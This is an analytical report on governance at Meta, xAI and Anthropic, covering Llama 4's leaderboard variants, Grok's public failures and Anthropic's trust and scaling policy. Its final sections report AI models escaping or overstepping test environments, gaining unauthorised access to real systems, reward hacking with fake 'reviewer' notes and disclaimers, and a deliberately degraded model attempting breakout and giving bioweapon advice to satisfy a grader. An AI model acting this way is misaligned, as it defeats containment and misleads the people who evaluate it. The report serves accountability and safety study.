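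Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from LMArena between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, compared with 10 for Google and one for the start-up Reka. Another 16 on LMArena's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong. The sample also covered the weeks when Meta was preparing a launch, so it probably makes Meta look more unusual than it was.

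### The best of several scores

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, but luck in the voting makes each copy come out at either 1190 or 1210, with equal probability. A company that enters one copy will average 1200. If it enters two and publishes the better score, it gets 1210 unless both copies come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is then

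0.75 × 1210 + 0.25 × 1190 = 1205

With five copies the average is 1209.4, though the model hasn't improved at all.

A score on LMArena has a typical error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The first column of results below assumes the variants are identical, so only luck separates their scores. The second assumes their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use for illustration. Both assume the variation follows a bell curve.

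| Variants tested | Average gain from publishing the best, identical variants | Average gain, variants that truly differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points |

The two columns cover most of what Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about. An early version of Singh and colleagues' simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 variants. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that this result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed, and that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between models. It also wrote that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. The published simulation shows a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants.

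LMArena, now called Arena, has a good case that luck plays a small part. In the example with 27 differing variants, about 38 of the 42 points come from picking a model that really is better at winning votes, and only about 4 from luck. LMArena put the effect of luck at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new users vote on the released model. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

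Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. Two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, but a company that publishes only the higher score still gains from the error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained to LMArena about how seldom its own model appeared. They disclosed this interest in the outcome, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

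However, the 38 points of real improvement are in winning LMArena's votes, which may not help people who use the model for something else. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures of data. When the share of LMArena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from LMArena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge, rather than people, had decided the win rates. The experiment suggests that a company can make a model much better at this kind of contest without making it more useful elsewhere, though it is not evidence of how Meta trained Llama 4.

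Meta not only chose its best variant for the leaderboard but also released a different model to the public. LMArena's defence depends on companies releasing the model that voters liked, so that users get any real improvement the testing found. The scores of Meta's private variants are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 1417 came from selection and how much from tuning. The drop when LMArena tested the public version is better evidence that the score was misleading than any calculation about 27 variants.

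Other companies faced the same temptation. Willison complained that LMArena's reply to the paper did not address the incentive it had created by letting vendors submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw those that scored poorly. OpenAI, by contrast, released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, which its trial users had preferred, and so discovered the problem within days.

### LeCun's account

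Yann LeCun, who had shaped Meta's AI research for more than a decade, discussed Llama 4 with the *Financial Times* as he left to start his own company. According to The Decoder, he said the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was very upset, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

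LeCun's account matches the public record for LMArena, but his claim that the practice extended to other benchmarks rests on his word. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* notes that Al-Dahle had earlier attributed outsiders' failure to reproduce Meta's results to differences between cloud services. Those differences could explain some uneven results in the first days, but not the gap on LMArena, where Meta had knowingly entered a different version of the model. LeCun also had reasons to be critical, since Meta had put a much younger executive over him and he disagreed with its heavy bet on language models.

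LeCun's remarks, as reported, don't establish whether Zuckerberg was angry about how staff had handled the results or about the weakness of the model itself. If he was angry about the handling, he probably hadn't known about it beforehand, which would mean that bad news hadn't reached him. But VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* attributes his frustration to disappointing progress on Llama, which could have angered him even if nobody had deceived him. It isn't publicly known who chose the LMArena entry or whether anyone objected.

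### Explanations for a weak model

The tuned entry explains the misleading score but not why the public version of Maverick lagged. One explanation is that Meta kept its researchers apart from the people building products. Its Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) worked on long-term science, while the generative AI group built Llama. By Conway's reasoning, this separation would have made it harder for the groups to share knowledge. Capacity describes a company torn between scientific integrity and commercial ambition, but it draws this from LeCun's interview, so it adds no independent evidence. Separation also can't fully explain the lag, since Google's researchers and product teams were divided for years and its Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of Llama 4.

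Another explanation is pressure from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap, freely downloadable models threatened Llama's position. Meta certainly had this rival in mind, as Al-Dahle wrote in his launch post that Maverick matched DeepSeek's v3 at reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters, the internal numbers a model uses for each piece of text. This makes haste plausible, but a comparison in an advertisement does not show that managers cut training or testing short.

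The effect of departures on Llama 4 is harder to assess. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, left in May 2025, after the launch, so losing her cannot have weakened the model. Many others left after the model's poor reception and the reorganisation, so their departures may have been a result of the failure rather than a cause.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta changed its leaders, structure and staff within about five months. In June 2025 it invested around $15 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On June 30, Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. The new division combined Meta's foundation model, product and FAIR teams and added a lab to develop the next generation of models, according to his memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained.

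That arrangement lasted less than two months. In August Wang split the division into four units, according to Chang and Wang's *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts*. TBD Lab would build the large models, FAIR would do research, and the other two would handle products and infrastructure. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to "Accelerate" Push Toward Superintelligence* reports that Wang also dissolved the AGI Foundations group. Research and product work were again in separate units, though now under one executive.

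In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared TBD Lab, which included many of its highly paid recruits. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that Wang told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Conway's point about large organisations supports his argument. The risk is that, with fewer conversations, nobody may ask whether it's right to advertise a score from a model the company isn't releasing. As reported, none of these changes gave anyone the job of checking such claims before publication.

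### The Muse models

Meta introduced Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4, as Axios reported. Meta's new line of models had not caught the leaders by September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI held the top places on the Artificial Analysis index. An index position is an imperfect measure of how well the reorganisation worked, because rivals were improving too, and Meta could have made much better models than Llama 4 without catching up.

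On September 15, 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse a model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent. Zuckerberg was responding to a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI companies to slow down. He said Meta had delayed its own product without asking others to go first, and that other companies could do the same. He also said that Meta used independent evaluators and devoted most of its computing power to serving users.

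A delay of several months sets a company back in this industry, and choosing one would be more cautious than anything known about the Llama 4 launch. But the only evidence for the reason is Zuckerberg's statement, which he made while arguing that companies could be trusted to set their own pace. He did not say what faults the extra work found or who first asked for more time. Google postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro in the same year because it trailed competitors, and the same concern may have partly motivated Meta. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can order a delay even if investors dislike it, but he is also free to decide against the next one.

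Zuckerberg also argued that companies have a natural incentive to build trustworthy agents, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. Llama 4 complicates that argument, because LMArena voters preferred its chatty version to models that later outranked the public version. Users will notice an agent that ignores instructions, but they are less likely to notice one that flatters them or has a security hole, and customers can't reject a product over faults they don't see. Legal liability, which Zuckerberg also mentioned, might do more to discourage those hidden faults.

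It is hard to say whether money, talent or structure did most to produce Muse, because Meta changed them together. Money alone is the weakest explanation, since Meta was already rich when it built Llama 4. After Llama 4, it spent heavily on particular people and gave them the main job of building models. The new structure probably mattered more because it put these recruits in charge than because of how it arranged the teams, which Meta rearranged twice in two months. Talent is therefore the most likely explanation for whatever improved, but Meta also had another year to learn from its own mistakes and its rivals' published work, and the people who built Llama 4 might have used that year well too.

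## xAI: releasing models with a small safety staff

Elon Musk faced even fewer constraints at xAI than Zuckerberg does at Meta. He founded the company in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI and the other leading developers, and within about two years it had a model that beat theirs on several tests. Former employees say its safety team had two or three people at the time. Between May 2025 and January 2026, xAI's chatbot, Grok, failed in public three times.

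### Who controls xAI

Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported at the time that state law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the company gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. xAI did not announce the change, and a year later its lawyers were still calling it a benefit corporation in court. The yearly assessment would have given xAI some outside review, though it probably would not have prevented any of Grok's failures.

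xAI took over X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported the second deal. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) records that xAI's "sole director" approved it, and Musk signed for xAI as president. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares to the public, the company described both mergers as deals between businesses under common control. It also told investors that Musk would still be able to decide shareholder votes and elect most of the board after the sale. Anyone at xAI who wanted to stop a launch against Musk's wishes therefore had nobody above him to turn to.

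### The prompt change of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, including one about a baseball player's pay. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its code review and made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

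xAI had already had a warning. In February, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, covered the company's explanation. The chief engineer said the employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and xAI quickly reversed it. But blaming one person doesn't explain why one person could rewrite the instructions for a product with millions of users, or why somebody could do it again three months later.

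### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later and blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to the model. For 16 hours, the update had added old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to fear offending "politically correct" people. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

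xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not at fault. That may be right, but people on X were using the whole product, and the instructions were part of it. Either the update escaped the review that xAI had promised in May, or the review did not catch an obvious risk. Trying the instructions on a few dozen hateful posts would have been a cheap test.

### The sexualised images of January 2026

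In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person. Users soon began asking Grok to undress women. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, or about three a second, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

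Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This does not contradict the estimate, which also covered sexualised images without nudity. He added that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, though "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes get unexpected results. Hacking is a poor explanation for most of what happened. Someone who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress people since the previous spring, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

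The *Post* interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Two people said that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters mainly looked for copies of known illegal pictures, so they could miss a newly edited one. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. X's safety staff struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact, even though the companies had merged in March.

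xAI chose to have Grok produce sexual material, though the prompt failures might have been accidents. It originally told several teams to skip such material when labelling data so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that rule, and it asked staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual content. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025) relays a Business Insider report, based on accounts from more than 30 current and former workers, that xAI had built "sexy" and "unhinged" modes into Grok.

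Siddiqui and colleagues connect this change to usage. Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. xAI also released Ani, an anime-style companion whose instructions read, "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION." OpenAI had given usage data more weight than its testers' doubts about a flattering model, but nobody has shown that it instructed ChatGPT to be possessive.

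On January 9, xAI imposed its first restriction, limiting image generation on X to paying users, which critics described as charging for abuse. X later announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", but the *Post* found that people in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. The partial fix came about seven months after the post with 27 million views, whereas xAI had dealt with the earlier failures within a day or two.

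Musk and xAI did not respond to the *Post*'s questions. The largest AI developers had typically placed strict limits on editing pictures of people, which suggests that xAI could have acted differently. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service.

### The safety team

Two of the *Post*'s sources said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon. Three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, the same month the editing tools reached X.

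Field (2026) interviewed two former xAI employees for The Verge article *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said the company had let its safety team go and kept little review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images, and that staff made many release decisions in a group chat that included Musk and the whole company. The other said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." He also said that engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them.

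Both men were anonymous former employees, and they may be among the people who spoke to the *Post*. Some of their claims go further than the evidence. The second man said there was "zero safety whatsoever", although the first described some filters. But an organisation chart that Musk shared in February 2026 showed no safety team, which supports their account of safety's standing at the company. The *Post* reported that xAI had by then begun recruiting more safety staff.

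Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). He is partly right, because a separate team can be under-resourced, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly was, or cut off from the engineers. But Uber's self-driving group is a counterexample, because operational safety was nobody's main job there. This approach also works only if ordinary engineers can raise problems without being punished.

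Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 that xAI dismissed him the previous September for complaining about Grok's safety, shortly before he was due to present his safety findings. Bellan (2026) reports in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* that Kim's complaint is directed at his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rather than Musk. Kim alleges that Musk ordered proper testing and that Ba ignored the order. He also alleges that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one, and that Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests required by EU law, until Musk intervened.

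These are allegations by someone seeking damages, and xAI did not immediately respond to them. They conflict with the second former employee's claim to Field that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship. Musk might have wanted both looser rules on offensive speech and tests for weapons risks. Fortune (2026) describes Ba as the leader of both research and safety at xAI. If Kim is right, the person in charge of safety also had the strongest reason to release quickly, a conflict similar to the one at Uber, where the head of operations served as safety manager. Musk's control over the company would not have helped unless somebody told him his orders were being ignored.

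### The missing report on Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts. It published no system card, the safety report that leading developers usually release with a new model, and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. Researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that xAI had released the model "without any documentation of their safety testing", as Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* recounts. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless.

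Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, and both critics had an interest in making xAI look careless. Other companies' records were also mixed. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Marks argued that the other companies at least tested their models before release and documented the results, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities (Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*). An anonymous researcher who tried Grok 4 reported finding "no meaningful safety guardrails". Both accounts could be true, because a company can test for a danger without doing much to reduce it.

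xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, and a risk management framework alongside it. This shows that even a tiny safety team could produce the documents, but they came too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch. The practice did not last either. In July 2026, the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 with no model card or safety results, according to Forkast, which noted in its coverage of a later release that the card was still missing.

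### Speed, quality and acceptable output

A company with very few safety staff can evidently build a model that leads on some capability tests. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Artificial Analysis found xAI's Grok 4 beat the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on tests of scientific reasoning, competition maths and coding. It came fourth on another coding test. In xAI's own tests, it scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, nearly double the 8.6% of its closest competitor.

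It is less clear that having so few safety staff made xAI faster. xAI could copy methods that its rivals had already proved, and it had plenty of money, which may also explain its speed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that investors had just put in $20 billion during the image scandal, $5 billion more than Musk had sought. Training a model takes months, but checking a change to a prompt takes hours, and OpenAI's compressed tests of GPT-4o took a week. The reviews that might have prevented the May and July failures would therefore have taken xAI very little time.

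Both of Field's sources thought that xAI was stuck catching up. In March 2026, when only two of his 11 co-founders remained, Musk said that the company "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). He had earlier said that some departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Many things could have held xAI back, including its leaders' quarrels over which features to build, which one of Field's sources described.

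Some of the criticism of Grok is about taste, but the three failures are not a matter of taste. Musk compared the nudity he would allow, of imaginary adults, to that in an R-rated film. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX told investors some modes were meant to be "more candid, direct, or less reserved". An adult may reasonably prefer a chatbot that swears or writes erotica, and would find a more restrained model worse. However, xAI disowned the South Africa claims and the antisemitic posts, and Musk said that Grok was supposed to refuse illegal images. The women in the edited photographs had not chosen a permissive product. Answering a baseball question with a conspiracy theory is also a failure of quality, even if the model does well at maths.

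The clearer trade-off at xAI was between safety and growth. Worldwide daily downloads of Grok rose 72% between January 1 and 19 compared with the same days in December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings as the scandal spread. Some of those users may have come for the new model he was promoting, so the images may not fully explain the increase. The legal and financial consequences came more slowly, as California's attorney general, the British communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. In its share filing, SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, which it said had happened before (The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026)). It had also set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints about sexualised images,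 according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

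## Anthropic: a structure designed to resist commercial pressure

Anthropic's founders set out to limit their own power, whereas nobody at xAI could overrule Elon Musk. The seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the next year. They later gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect most of its directors, and published a policy tying each model's safeguards to the harm it could do. Anthropic builds the Claude models, which compete with OpenAI's for first place. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

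### Who holds the votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the founders thought this status was not enough. The law permits directors to consider the public, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so directors have little incentive to consider anyone else. The founders therefore created the Trust, whose trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes.

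Anthropic went public with five classes of stock. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe who holds them.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on most other matters, including the other three directors |
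| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | The remaining 49.9% on those matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share, so four people can outvote every public investor. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Classes E and F disappear.

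The Trust's powers are not permanent. Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change them by agreement with the board or the other stockholders, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change them without the trustees. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the objection that investors might remove a trust that got in their way.

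Under the new structure, public investors cannot overrule the Trust on their own. But the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that the founders and employees together can. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which may favour people who care less about their own wealth. Even so, the trustees are better protected from public investors than from the people who run Anthropic, whom they are supposed to hold to account.

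### The Trust's record

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. But they could replace the four directors they appoint with people willing to dismiss him. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, giving directors appointed by the Trust a majority.

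Anthropic describes the Trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director, delayed a model or overturned a management decision. They may have influence that outsiders can't see, for example if executives drop plans they expect the trustees to dislike. Anthropic said from the start that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure its leaders had reason to test future models carefully rather than race to be first.

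Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is relevant experience for judging whether a risky product is ready. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they must rely on Anthropic's staff to explain what a model can do, much as NASA's reviewers relied on project engineers. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominating committee.

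OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they had to reinstate him because they needed the staff and Microsoft's computers. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar problem. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If the trustees wanted to hold back a major model, executives could argue that the company needed the income. Anthropic could afford a delay more easily than many companies, though, since it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale.

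### The third version of the policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from any company, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own security and deployment measures. As a model became capable of more serious harm, the company had to meet a stricter level.

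Anthropic's central promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The promise covered training as well as release because, even before the public can use a model, somebody might steal it or it might do damage during testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. It also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and regular Risk Reports with provision for outside review.

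Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument against the old pledge was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. Anthropic could also point out that it had always been free to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

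That argument has some force, but the new condition rarely requires a pause in a close race. In early September 2026, for example, Anthropic's best model was tied with OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index, so by that measure Anthropic had no lead. Companies are also most tempted to skip safeguards when a rival is close behind them. The old pledge was the kind of advance agreement that Kroll and colleagues recommend. Anthropic removed it while training Mythos Preview, a model it later considered valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The old policy might not have stopped that model, since Anthropic might have judged its safeguards adequate.

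GovAI gave the change a mixed review. It welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports but noted they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worried that rivals would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep promises it would not follow. That honesty is an improvement, but it also makes the earlier promise look less valuable than many people had supposed.

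Under version 2.2, the chief executive and another senior official proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The trustees therefore had no veto, and in February their appointees did not yet hold a majority on the board. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four times in less than five months, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some revisions may be minor, but employees deciding whether to object to a launch need to know which promises still apply.

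### Faults in Claude's output

Anthropic's governance is designed mainly to address catastrophic risks, and it has had little obvious effect on ordinary quality. In September 2025 the company published a post-mortem of three technical faults that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users noticed the decline, but Anthropic's evaluations did not capture it well, and its privacy rules made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations that had gone wrong. The company denied that it ever reduced quality because of high demand.

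A second post-mortem, in April 2026, identified three causes of problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One was a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. The other two were deliberate changes. Staff had lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten users' waits, and later told the model to keep its answers shorter, which hurt its coding. Anthropic reversed both changes and admitted that the first had been the wrong trade-off.

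The change to the default amount of reasoning is the best evidence of a cultural problem, because it favoured waiting time, which is easy to measure, over the quality of long programming tasks, which is harder to measure. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with its flattering update when it trusted favourable user data over its testers. But the three faults in 2025 and the bug in 2026 could have happened at any company running a complicated service on several kinds of hardware. Publishing the post-mortems was good practice, though in both cases users had complained for weeks before Anthropic identified all the causes.

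Customers continued to complain about quality that summer. thezvi wrote that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. He thought Opus 5.5, released in September, was clearly the best model available. Despite the complaints, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters.

### Evaluations connected to the internet

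On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, explains what went wrong. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. A configuration error had left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

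Anthropic had relied largely on that configuration to contain the models. It had no reliable process for checking that a test environment was sealed, and it generally reviewed only a sample of the test transcripts afterwards. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April. Anthropic began the investigation that found them only in July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped from a test environment. For up to three months, nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about this serious failure in its tests.

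The company blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. It suspected that the models had engaged in "motivated reasoning", possibly explaining away signs that the systems were real, and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. It had described both faults in earlier safety reports. It also argued that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, because they happened in another organisation's environment. This is accurate but incomplete, because Anthropic had supplied a model without safeguards and could have set conditions for its use.

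Microsoft and OpenAI had split responsibility in a similar way before Bing Chat's release. An evaluator may assume that the developer understands what its model might do, while the developer assumes that the evaluator has secured the test. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation testing such models to check the network before each evaluation, state clearly what was off limits, and monitor the model continuously. These precautions required no scientific breakthrough, so Anthropic could have asked for them earlier.

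The failure is harder to blame on Anthropic's culture in particular. OpenAI had a larger incident that July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Three organisations with different owners and incentives had all underestimated what a capable model might do in a test, which suggests a weakness across the field. Anthropic still had less excuse than most, because it had already recorded the relevant faults in its models.

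### The measures of spring and summer

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. Staff built a monitor for these tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. The company also suspended for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some were still waiting for a manual review. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

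These pauses followed public embarrassment, so they are weaker evidence of a cautious culture than Anthropic's actions earlier in the year. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. For example, it addressed notes to a nonexistent "reviewer" and added excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than staff could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them and required each faulty one to pass a new review before anyone could use it again.

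The company also began a security programme in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and some researchers left model training to help. The engineers were about 3% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed by late September, and the effort was much smaller than Microsoft's halt to Windows development in 2002. But Anthropic acted before a public failure forced it to, and gave each team strict conditions to meet before returning to its old work. It still overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

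Anthropic then tested how much the training environments mattered by training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. The results make it plausible that poor quality control in training can produce a dangerous model, which is a sound reason for the April freeze. They do not show that the freeze prevented an incident, because the experiment used a concentrated set of faulty environments and Anthropic ran it on its own models.

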